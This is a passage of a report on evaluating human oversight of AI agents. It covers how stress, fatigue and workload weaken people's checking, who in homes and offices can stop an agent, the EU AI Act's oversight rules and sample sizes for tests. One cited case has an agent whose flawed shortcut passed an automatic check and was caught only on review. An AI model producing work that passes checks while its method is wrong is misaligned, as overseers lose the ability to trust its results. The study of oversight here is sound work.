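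The specialists replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. These mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to rule out chance.

The specialists had some reason to rely on the AI more when hurried, since their average error under the countdown was 12.2 points with it and 15.3 without it. But the extra reliance does harm when the AI is wrong, which is when a person most needs to override it.

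Time pressure can weaken a bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which appears to analyse the same experiment, found that specialists followed the AI more closely when it agreed with their own mistaken estimate, but that this tendency was weaker under the countdown.

An earlier study, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), compared a deadline with the risk of losing money. In it, 302 paid online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They gave an answer, saw advice from an AI that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. They normally earned $0.50 for each correct answer. For some reviews they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and for others they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

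The deadline made people slightly less accurate. Those who saw a written explanation with the advice became clearly worse at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Yet people took only 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a deadline, so they hurried more than they had to. A countdown on an approval prompt could therefore worsen people's decisions even if it gives them enough time.

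The risk of losing money had the opposite effect on speed. People spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. A test that combined a deadline with a financial penalty could show no change in speed because the two effects cancelled out.

In both experiments, participants received advice after forming their own opinion, and nothing happened until they answered. Users of an agent often see the proposed action before forming any opinion, and some agents carry on unless the user stops them. Time pressure seems likely to make these users approve more readily too, but the experiments can't show by how much.

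### Workload, fatigue and taking back control

Research on automation comes closer to supervising an agent, because the machine does the work and a person has to step in when it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students ran a simulated air traffic control centre. For half of them, software normally moved aircraft that were on course to pass too close to each other, and for the other half it only highlighted the possible conflicts. The software missed six of the 30 conflicting pairs, and the students whose software normally moved the aircraft took about 12 seconds longer than the others to respond to these.

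Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of catching the next failure fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally catches 60% of failures would then catch about 46%. An extra point of fatigue would reduce that student's rate from 60% to about 52%. These are associations, since nobody assigned students a heavier workload, and the busiest moments may also have contained the hardest failures.

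The results also differed from an earlier study by the same group, which used the more independent software. In that study, people responded more slowly as their trust rose, and those who were less tired than most responded faster as their fatigue rose. Neither result replicated. Workload made a difference only in the second study. The new participants had done an extra hour of work beforehand and reported more fatigue and workload, which might explain part of the difference. Because the results are so unstable, a company shouldn't use tiredness ratings to decide whether a particular user is fit to approve a contract.

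Tired people can also keep detecting problems while becoming worse at judging their own decisions. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 military personnel awake for about 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the seabed for threats, while software marked possible targets. They found 79% of the targets when rested and 78% the next morning, when they also finished faster. But by then they were more confident when they mistook a harmless object for a target. They also trusted the software less, although it worked just as before.

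The study never tested tired participants without the software, so it can't show that the software kept their performance up. The researchers think training and practice are a better explanation, partly because participants in their earlier work had also kept up their performance without the software. A parent with a new baby has no such training in reading energy contracts. But the finding about confidence is a reason to ask tired participants how sure they are, as well as to record what they stop. Someone who is wrongly sure that a contract is fine has no reason to ask their partner to look at it.

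### Busy people and their agents

The three studies of agents here contain some related evidence, though none deliberately stressed some users and compared them with calm ones. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", and another said that when really busy they might not notice they had stopped checking. Surveying people about whether they check an agent's work under pressure would miss such lapses.

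In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Fixing the defect presumably accounts for part of the difference. But participants also spent 62% of the time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A deadline could easily cut these pauses without reducing visible activity.

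Keeping people involved while an agent works also demands mental effort from them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested a tool that engages users during the wait. Its 16 participants considered more alternatives with the tool, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The extra effort may be worthwhile for someone at a desk, but less so for someone who started the agent so they could cook dinner.

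The workload grows further when several agents need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines how agents should share one person's limited attention, including when an agent should look for missing information itself or withdraw a question it has already asked. If customers run several agents at once, a test with one agent will make their job look easier than it is. Someone who notices the exit fee in a single prompt may miss it when a travel agent and a shopping agent are also waiting for answers.

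### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, act immediately to correct it and follow a memorised procedure. The procedure included setting two switches that cut off the automatic movement. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, allowed such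 assumptions.

Boeing put pilots in a simulator that reproduced only the movement MCAS would cause, not the sensor fault that might set MCAS off. On the accident flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and produced conflicting readings of speed and altitude. The accident crews therefore had several alarms competing for their attention, while the pilots in the simulator had one problem to recognise. The board cites research showing that competing alarms can narrow attention and delay the right response.

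Crews also responded differently to the same fault. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew used the switches after several automatic movements and landed safely. The crew on the accident flight spent six minutes countering more than 20 automatic movements and didn't fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew crashed even though they had discussed the switches and apparently used them. The aircraft was still out of balance, and the data suggest that the switches were back on shortly before the crash.

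The board made seven recommendations to the FAA, which asked it to:

- make Boeing, and the makers of other large aircraft, consider every alarm that a failure could set off, and change designs, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed (two recommendations);
- alert regulators in other countries;
- develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses, then write them into its rules (two recommendations);
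- set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, then require those systems (two recommendations).

Dana Schulze of the NTSB also suggested testing regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots, HeraldNet reported. Aerospace America said the aim was to consider how the average pilot might react. Even that would not be enough if the average result was acceptable but some crews still couldn't cope.

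A test of an agent can easily repeat Boeing's omission, although a cockpit emergency is far more severe than an energy contract and pilots are far better trained than families. Suppose the supplier's website fails halfway through the sign-up. Within a minute, the mother might get an error message from the agent, a fraud warning from her bank, an email welcoming her to the new supplier and a prompt to try again. If researchers show her only the prompt, they are testing a different problem. They should first run the real agent through the failure, record everything that reaches the customer, and reproduce it all in the test. The participants should include ordinary customers, since the company's own testers already know which message matters.

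### Adding stress to a test

Researchers can create moderate pressure without frightening anyone. For the energy agent, they could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose a condition that occurs in real use.** Product records might show that many people answer prompts during working hours, which would make workload the first thing to test. Adding one condition at a time makes the results easier to interpret.
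2. **Test everyone in a calm session too.** Half the participants should have the calm session first. Researchers should vary the planted failure between sessions, as they do in the six-week retest of new users.
3. **Use a realistic deadline.** If the supplier holds a price for 60 seconds, the test should do the same. Researchers can add a second version in which each person gets 80% of the time they needed when calm. The first version shows what will happen to customers, and the second shows how people cope with a similar degree of hurry.
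4. **Add a second task and interruptions.** Participants could enter receipts into a budget while the agent works, and get a phone call ten seconds after the prompt appears. Researchers should score the second task, because someone who abandons it has escaped the extra workload. It must also suit the participant. A spoken quiz would drown out a screen reader, so the test would measure the clash between two voices.
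5. **Put a little money at stake.** Participants could start with a £10 bonus that shrinks if the family ends the session worse off. Refusing a good contract should cost money as well. Such a bonus is an exception to the rule that pay shouldn't depend on catching failures, and it belongs only in a test of high stakes.
6. **Find tired people instead of making people tired.** Researchers can invite someone once after a night shift and once after a day off. They should arrange transport for anyone too tired to drive. Smith and colleagues made sure that an alert person took each participant home.
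7. **Set limits and let people stop.** The consent form should say that some sessions will be hurried and busy, and how long they will last. There should be no insults, staged emergencies or threats. Participants should be able to stop with one word or one button and keep their full pay. Someone who has panic attacks could choose a milder version.
8. **Check that the pressure worked.** After each decision, participants rate how hurried, busy, tired and tense they felt. These questions should come after the decision, so that they don't interrupt it.

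Step 5 needs care, because a group with a worse interface would lose more money. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, someone who guessed at random would have lost an average of 15 cents for each review that carried the $0.80 penalty, but the researchers guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour. Researchers running the energy test could go further and raise everyone's bonus to the full £10 after the debrief.

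They should also record who stops early and why, since dropouts can make a group look safer than it is.

A fitness watch can't replace the ratings in step 8. Dissanayake and colleagues found that heart and breathing measures did not reliably differ between tasks where people caught a silent defect and tasks where they missed it. Physical arousal mostly declined as people settled into the session. If participants' ratings don't rise in the conditions meant to create pressure, the test may not have put them under any, so a good result doesn't show that they can withstand it.

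As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, a countdown doesn't reproduce a day's backlog, poor sleep or tension with coworkers, and no ethical test will show what someone does during a real emergency. In that situation, an agent is safer if it delays a critical action until the person has time to consider it.

The comparison with the calm session helps the company choose a fix. Suppose 70% of people stop the contract when calm, 68% with a deadline and 45% with a second task. Extending the deadline would then help little. The agent should instead hold the prompt until the person is free, or repeat the warning about the fee when they return to the prompt.

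### Whether stress widens the gap between groups

Stress may hurt some groups more because they have less time or attention to spare. Suppose the unwanted contract goes through after 30 seconds unless the user stops it. When calm, a sighted user needs 20 seconds and a screen-reader user needs 28, so both can stop it. If pressure slows each of them by a fifth, the sighted user needs 24 seconds and can still stop it, but the screen-reader user needs almost 34 and is too late. Someone reading in a second language could similarly run short of attention under stress, because translating already takes up much of it.

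The gap can also shrink. If 70% of one group and 20% of another stop the contract when calm, the second group's rate can drop by at most 20 points. Under pressure the rates might be 45% and 15%, which reduces the gap from 50 points to 30 but makes both groups less safe. People who face a difficulty every day may also have protective habits, such as checking that each action has worked, as experienced screen-reader users do.

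The existing evidence doesn't show which is more likely. In the pathology experiment, less experienced specialists relied more on the AI overall, but the researchers didn't test whether the countdown affected them more. Griffiths and colleagues found that students who were generally more tired than the others did not lose significantly more from a further rise in fatigue, although the earlier study had found that the effect of fatigue depended on how tired people usually were. Those were differences among students, so we can infer little from them about disability or language.

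Researchers therefore need to test every important user group both in calm conditions and under pressure. They can't take the 25-point drop they measured in sighted users and subtract it from the calm result for people who use screen readers.

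## Authority to stop an agent at home and at work

A rested user with plenty of time can understand the £400 exit fee and still let the contract go through, because the decision belongs to someone else. Suppose the father reads the fee over the mother's shoulder. The agent runs on her account and she handles the bills. Whether he stops it depends on his permission, his right, his willingness and the cost:

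| | Meaning | What could hold him back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | The software accepts his command | The stop button works only from the mother's login |
| Recognised right | The others accept that he has a say | The couple agreed that she deals with contracts |
| Willingness | He is prepared to use that right | He assumes she has read the terms |
| Cost | What happens to him if he does | A row, especially if the contract turns out to be fine |

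People can have permission to stop an agent without having the right to, and vice versa. A teenager who knows the passcode can stop the agent without being entitled to, while a father whose name is on the energy bill is entitled to stop it but may have no way to do so. People's willingness to stop an agent is harder to separate from the consequences they would face for stopping it, but the two need different remedies. Making it easier to disagree would help a father who fears an argument, but not one who thinks his wife has already checked.

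### Who lives with the agent

An agent usually works from one person's account. That person gets the prompts, but others in the home may know something the owner doesn't, as in these invented cases:

| Person | What they notice | Why they may not stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teenager | The agent is about to pay a fake parking fine | Their parents don't let them touch household money |
| Older relative | The agent is cancelling the phone line that their emergency alarm uses | A son set up the account, and they don't want to seem confused |
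| Carer | A medicine delivery has moved to a day when nobody is home | The family never gave them a login |
| Guest | The agent is about to let a stranger in | They don't know what is normal in this house |
| Cleaner | The agent has ordered a product that will damage the floor | Last time they complained, they lost hours |

Domestic workers show most clearly how much a person's authority depends on where they are. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK who used AI-driven cameras or speakers both in an employer's home and in their own. In employers' homes, they mostly described themselves as bystanders with little or no control. In their own homes, most of them owned the devices and chose the settings. Because the same person can be in charge of the devices at home and powerless over them at work,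 a questionnaire about assertiveness would poorly predict who will stop an agent.

Several of these workers felt unable to turn down jobs with intrusive monitoring because they feared losing work, endangering their visas or being blacklisted. One nanny had seen a colleague slapped after their employer spotted her on camera using her phone. When the employer demanded the nanny's own phone, she handed it over at once. Participants said their placement agencies sided with employers and offered no privacy training.

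Some employers also asked workers to check what children said to smart speakers, which exposed the workers to blame if something went wrong. A family could similarly ask a nanny to watch its agent without letting her stop it. Even if she were allowed to stop it, her command would probably leave a record, and participants already worried that employers would consult device logs in disputes about their work.

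These are workers' own accounts, and the researchers didn't interview employers or inspect devices. The devices also didn't spend money or sign contracts. The study explains why someone might keep quiet, but doesn't measure how often people do.

A legal right doesn't necessarily give people more power at home. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compared 30 interviews about smart homes in Jordan from 2022 with 28 from 2025, after Jordan introduced a data protection law. The law made people more aware of privacy, but households also used it to present their monitoring as legal, whereas before they had justified it as security. Most domestic workers in Jordan are migrants, and under the sponsorship system they can't resign, change employer or leave the country without their employer's written approval. A notice saying "Anyone in this home can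 stop the agent" would mean little to them, and an employer could use it to blame a worker for not stopping it.

Relatives can have unequal control too. One of the UK workers said that only their father could manage or delete the family's camera recordings, because "He sees himself as the head of the family". A study by He and colleagues found that men often managed the devices while women were "passenger" users. A test that recruits only account owners in such homes would include mostly men.

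### What families want from an agent

Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, asked 13 American parents, each with a child aged 13 to 15, to design agents for their own homes. The families preferred several agents in familiar roles (a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist) to a single safety agent. They wanted boundaries between what the different agents knew, and the children wanted a say in how safety information reached their parents. The researchers therefore proposed features such as a separate memory for each agent and requests for consent during the conversation.

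Giving each agent a separate memory protects the privacy of a teenager who tells the therapist agent about bullying, but it could also hide a fact that someone needs to catch a mistake. If the parents have told only the therapist agent that they may split up, the household manager agent will have no reason to avoid a two-year energy contract. Passing on the reason would betray a confidence, but the therapist agent could ask permission to tell the household manager "no long contracts for now".

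The families were mostly white and well educated, and were describing agents they hadn't used. Parents and children who volunteer to spend two hours discussing safety together probably get on better than average.

### Controlling partners

Shared devices can help one partner control another. A study by Stephenson and others, summarised by He and colleagues, examined the barriers that survivors of domestic violence face when they try to detect and limit abuse in smart homes. The barriers often came from shared ownership, devices that were hard to understand, and weak legal and practical support. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research showing that people with more authority in a household often manage devices for the others, which lets them monitor or influence the rest of the household.

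An agent could make this worse because it can act as well as record information. A controlling husband who owns the account could tell it to forward his wife's messages, cancel her doctor's appointments or block any purchase over £10. The agent would be working as its owner intended, so a test that checks only for the agent's mistakes would miss the problem.

Features that help other families could put Anna in danger. If she pauses a transfer and the app announces "Anna paused this payment", her husband learns that she is resisting. But if the app tells nobody, an ordinary couple may not find out why their rent is late. For private matters, a separate account that the other partner can't see is probably safest, but for joint payments, no message suits both couples.

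Researchers shouldn't ask couples to act out abuse, or recruit survivors to relive it. They can ask organisations that support survivors to review the design. Engineers can then play the abuser, for example by trying to get back into an account from an old tablet after the partner has removed the abuser's access.

### When an override should not prevail

Letting everyone stop any action isn't safe either. A ten-year-old could cancel the order for a brother's inhaler because the prompt interrupted a game. An abusive husband could cancel the train ticket his wife has bought to get away. Requiring both partners to approve each action would protect them from contracts the other entered carelessly, but it would also let an abuser block anything the other partner tried to do.

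The right to pause an action can be wider than the right to cancel it. A company might start with these rules:

- For a shared contract, anyone who has to pay can cancel, and others in the home can pause it for an hour.
- For one person's medical care, travel, private messages or own money, only that person decides, or someone with legal authority to decide for them.
- Nobody else can pause an action if the delay could injure someone.

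Under these rules, the teenager who spots the fake parking fine can hold up the payment, and a parent then decides. The hour also limits the damage if the teenager is wrong. The rules will still fail in some homes, because software can't easily tell who is liable for a bill or whether someone agreed freely.

*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) proposes a single agent that mediates between members of a household, with "autonomy sliders" and a shared family hub. Someone would still have to control the sliders. Chandra and Navneet developed the idea partly in a workshop with 12 people, so there is little evidence yet that it would settle a real dispute.

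A test should therefore include some overrides that ought to fail. If the child can cancel the inhaler, the product fails the test, even though the agent obeyed the child.

### Disagreeing with a system at work

At work, the person who could stop a mistake is often not the one who would pay for it. Suppose an agent is about to renew the energy contract for a company's branch office. A bad contract would cost the company £4,000, and holding up a good one would cost £200. If *p* is the probability that the contract is bad, the company gains from a stop when

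p × £4,000 > (1 − p) × £200,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 5%. Now suppose that, for the clerk, blame for a needless delay feels as bad as losing £300, but blame for a bad contract that the agent recommended feels like losing only £100. The clerk gains from a stop when

p × £100 > (1 − p) × £300,

which requires *p* to be above 75%. A clerk who is 60% sure that the contract is bad will say nothing, although the company would want them to speak up at 6%.

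Workers describe this imbalance themselves. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, one participant said that once the system had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending", while following it needed little explanation. Another participant described managers' frustration with people who ignored the system, because "it breaks everything for everyone else". That complaint can be fair, since a clerk who quietly departs from the agent's plan causes trouble for people whose schedules depend on it, even when the clerk is right. The agent should therefore tell everyone affected when somebody stops it.

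Rank makes it harder to stop an agent that is carrying out a manager's instruction, since doing so looks like contradicting the manager. Targets also make it harder. A clerk with 40 renewals to finish in 400 minutes has 10 minutes for each, so a query that takes half an hour uses up the time for three. People who are liable for a bad contract may check it carefully, but if the company asks for reasons only when someone departs from the agent's advice, agreeing is safer.

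Requiring a second signature may add less protection than it seems. If a clerk catches half of all bad contracts and a manager independently catches half of the rest, they stop 75%. If the manager signs whatever the clerk sends, they stop 50%. If the clerk also checks less carefully because the manager will be checking, they could stop fewer than the clerk would alone.

Staff who are formally allowed to overrule a system can still be unable to do so in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which affected how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or banned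 changes because they feared scrutiny from above. People may also avoid overriding a system in case it later proves right, according to the same publication.

Warehouse workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) did not even have permission to overrule the software. When it gave them an unfair task, they had to appeal to a manager. An appeal also takes time. Suppose the energy agent will sign in 5 minutes. The clerk needs 1 minute to spot the fee and 1 minute to write to the manager, who takes 10 minutes to reply. The time margin is 5 − (1 + 1 + 10) = −7 minutes. If the clerk can pause the agent within a few seconds of spotting the fee, almost 4 minutes remain, and the manager can decide later whether the agent should continue.

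More overriding isn't always better. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence that staff who screened reports of child maltreatment helped reduce racial disparities by adjusting how they responded to an algorithm's risk scores. But it also cites evidence that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black. A company that gives its staff more authority should check whom their overrides help and harm, as well as how many they make.

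### The time that oversight takes

Staff also need time to find out whether they should object. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer published by Data & Society in July, describes five cooperating agents that had to work out which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour just to read it.

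Checking only the answer can miss a faulty method, though it would be quicker. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages. That fly happened to be typical, so the result passed the automatic test, and the scientists found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

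The primer divides this work into guiding the agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs, and auditing it afterwards. Each takes time and skill. Passi and Singh argue that companies nevertheless treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. Users then risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones". A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame and so protects the system and its designers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

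They want organisations that use agents to name who can halt one, withdraw its passwords and other credentials, demand a rerun, inspect its records, escalate a concern or contest a result. They also want these duties to count as part of someone's job rather than be added to a full workload. This seems right, and an evaluator can easily check whether an organisation has named someone by asking five employees who is allowed to halt the agent. If the employees give three different answers, nobody has a recognised right to halt it.

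The fieldwork supports the argument about effort better than the one about authority. The scientists' job was to find faults in the agents. A clerk who delays a manager's project by stopping an agent is in a much weaker position.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into law for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sift job applications. Article 14 is about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

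- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

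The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain serious risks. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

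Article 14 deals mainly with permission, and Article 26 adds the right to use it. Neither expressly protects an overseer from a bad appraisal for stopping an agent too often, although "support" could arguably include such protection. Neither article sets a pass mark, such as the share of failures that overseers must catch.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay on 29 June, according to its *Timeline*. Under the amending law the EU then adopted, both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities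 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Many agents will fall outside the rules even then. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. An agent that renews an office's energy contract would probably not be high-risk, but one that a company uses to sift CVs or manage performance could be. According to Data Protection Report's explanation of the Commission's guidelines, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), adding a human approver wouldn't change that. Deployers' duties also don't cover personal, non-professional use, so a family has no legal duty under Article 26 to give the father a stop button.

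### Two tests with several people

The usual test pairs one participant with one agent, so it can't show whether someone other than the account holder could stop the agent. The two tests below use several people in their real-life roles.

Researchers recruit couples who live together and interview each person alone. If either is afraid to disagree with the other, the researchers cancel the session without telling the other why, and privately offer the person who is afraid details of support services. Otherwise, both read about the family's move. The account owner answers emails in one room and gets a prompt showing the £165 monthly price. The partner, who has no account, is in the kitchen, where a shared tablet shows the full terms, including the £400 fee.

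In one version the partner can only speak to the owner, in another they can pause the agent, and in a third they can cancel the contract. Each couple also sees a good contract whose fee expires before the move, so that researchers can count false stops. In half of the homes, the person who usually handles the bills plays the partner. If these people stop the bad contract much more often than other partners with the same buttons, their usual role affects the result as well as the software.

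The same method would be risky with a nanny and her real employer. Researchers should recruit domestic workers independently of their employers and have an actor play the employer.

**A junior employee with a deadline.** An agent is renewing twelve energy contracts for a company's offices. A manager tells a junior employee, "All twelve need to be done by three o'clock." The employee's notes show that one office will close in six months, but the manager's notes don't. The contract for that office lasts two years and has a £4,000 exit fee. The manager has other work and answers messages at their normal speed.

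Half of the managers add, "If one looks wrong, stop it, even if we finish late." Researchers should also vary whether the employee can cancel the contract, pause it or only send a message. The manager and the employee should hold those ranks in real life, but the manager should come from another team so that the employee has less to lose. The employer should see only group totals.

In both tests, researchers record who noticed the fee, who spoke, who could act and whether the agent obeyed. They interview everyone separately before the participants can compare notes, because someone who kept quiet may well have seen the problem. Some results might look like this:

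| Session | Who noticed? | Who spoke? | Who could act? | Did the agent obey? | What to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home 1 | Partner | Partner | Owner | Yes | Nothing |
| Home 2 | Partner | Nobody | Both | Nobody gave a command | Partner thought it was the owner's decision |
| Home 3 | Partner | Partner, but the owner didn't hear | Owner | No, it rejected the partner's command | Partner needs a pause button |
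| Office 1 | Employee | Employee | Manager | The command came too late | Employee needs a pause button |
| Office 2 | Employee | Nobody | Both | Nobody gave a command | Employee feared missing the deadline |
| Office 3 | Nobody | Nobody | Both | Nobody gave a command | The fee is too hard to see |

Of the five sessions that ended with the bad contract, only Office 3 calls for a more visible fee.

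The totals can also distinguish employees who miss a problem from those who notice it but don't act. Suppose 40 employees are told just about the deadline, and 30 notice the fee but only 9 stop the contract. Another 40 are also told that they may finish late, and 30 notice the fee and 21 stop the contract. Equal numbers noticed the fee, but permission to finish late more than doubled the number of stops. The company could start telling all employees this the same day, though it will work only as long as managers don't mark people down for finishing late.

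## How many participants are needed, and what to do with the results

In the office example, 9 of 40 employees stopped the bad contract under a deadline, and 21 of 40 stopped it when they knew they could finish late. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If the counts had been 12 and 18, chance would produce such a gap about one time in six, and the company could conclude very little. The number of participants a test needs depends on what the company wants to learn:

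| Aim | Example | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a problem | Reveal a fault that affects 1 user in 10 | 15 for a 79% chance, 29 for 95% |
| Limit a failure rate | Show that no more than 5% of users fail | 59 if nobody fails, 93 if one does |
| Compare two groups | Tell a 60% success rate from 40% | About 100 in each group |
| Compare the effect of stress on two groups | Tell a drop of 40 points from a drop of 20 | About 190 in each of four conditions |

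### Finding a problem and limiting its frequency

If a share *p* of users would run into a problem, the chance that at least one of *n* participants does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one screen-reader user in ten would approve the energy contract before hearing about the £400 exit fee, a test with 15 of these users has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of showing this at least once. One failure can be enough, because the debrief may show why it happened and the designers can then fix the problem.

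The FDA's minimum of 15 participants for each user group comes from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and never fewer than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but one found only 55%. For early tests, the companion to the IEC's usability standard suggests five to eight people, according to a 2019 trade column in Outsourced Pharma. For the final test, slides from the National Academies recommend 15 to 25 people per major user group.

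The FDA warns that the formula's assumptions don't hold in practice, mainly because people differ in how likely they are to meet a problem. If practised testers approve too early only 2% of the time, 15 of them have a 26% chance of revealing the fault. The minimum also has to apply to each group separately, because a sample of 15 customers that includes one screen-reader user has only a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects a tenth of screen-reader users.

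According to the same guidance, these tests aren't meant to measure how often an error occurs or to check that rate against a numerical limit. Fifteen people are far too few for that. Even if all 15 stop the contract, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%, because a group with that rate would produce 15 successes in a row about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 people with no failures (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

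### Comparing groups

To compare two groups, researchers need enough people in each for a real difference to stand out from chance:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the researchers want to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 60% and 40%, the result is 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 94 people per group, so 100 allows for a few dropouts. For 55% and 45%, it is almost 390, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

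Testing whether stress harms one group more than another is harder, because it compares two differences. Suppose stress lowers sighted users' success by 20 points and screen-reader users' by 40, and the researchers want to detect the extra 20. They now have four conditions (each group calm and each group stressed), so the same total number of people gives them half as many in each, and four uncertain averages contribute to the answer instead of two. If *v* is the variance of one person's result and *N* the total number of people, the variance of the estimate is

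two groups: 2 × v ÷ (N/2) = 4v/N

four conditions: 4 × v ÷ (N/4) = 16v/N

Equal precision therefore takes four times as many people, or about 750 instead of 190. If the extra harm is only 10 points, detecting it takes about 3,000. Most companies can't recruit the 1,500 screen-reader users this would require, so a report that stress had "no significantly different effect" on them usually means that the study was too small to detect one.

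### Getting more from fewer people

Repeated trials help, though less than the number of trials suggests, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between one person's results is *ρ*, then *n* people with *m* trials each are worth

n × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent observations. With four trials each and a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are worth about 210 observations, not 400. About 45 people per group could then replace the 94 above. Testing everyone both calm and stressed helps even more, since each person serves as their own comparison. With the same correlation, about 130 people per group would be enough to detect the extra 20 points, or 260 in total instead of 750.

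These gains don't extend to the estimate for ordinary use, which still has to come from each person's first planted failure.

A mixed model suits such data because it estimates how much results vary between people and between tasks as well as between groups, so one very careless participant doesn't count as four independent failures. *Lost in Simulation* used a related method, generalised estimating equations, because each participant had done four tasks. After adjustment, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, they were about 3.5 times as high, but this figure is rough because the study had only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the correlation was 0.3 in this study too, its comparison of countries could reliably detect only gaps of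 about 22 points or more.

More participants can't make up for too few tasks. If a thousand people all see the same exit fee, the results will give a precise estimate of how people handle that fee, but almost no information about how they would handle a bank statement attached to the wrong email.

The company can also use results from earlier tests. Suppose 80 of 100 screen-reader users stopped the contract in the previous version. The company might give this result a quarter of its full weight, counting it as 20 stops by 25 people. If 18 of 30 people stop the contract in the new version, the combined estimate is (20 + 18) ÷ (25 + 30), or 69%, compared with 60% from the new data alone. If the new version is worse, including the old data could hide the decline, so the company should publish both figures and explain how it chose the weight.

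### Many groups and very small ones

A company that compares ten equally safe groups with the rest of its customers has up to a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. The standard correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, but this makes real harm easier to miss. With ten comparisons and 95 people in each group, the chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40% drops from 80% to about 50%.

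It is better to decide before the test which few comparisons will affect the release decision, and to treat any other difference as a possible finding to check with new participants. Correcting for multiple comparisons is unnecessary if the rule requires every group to pass, because testing other groups doesn't make an unsafe group more likely to pass.

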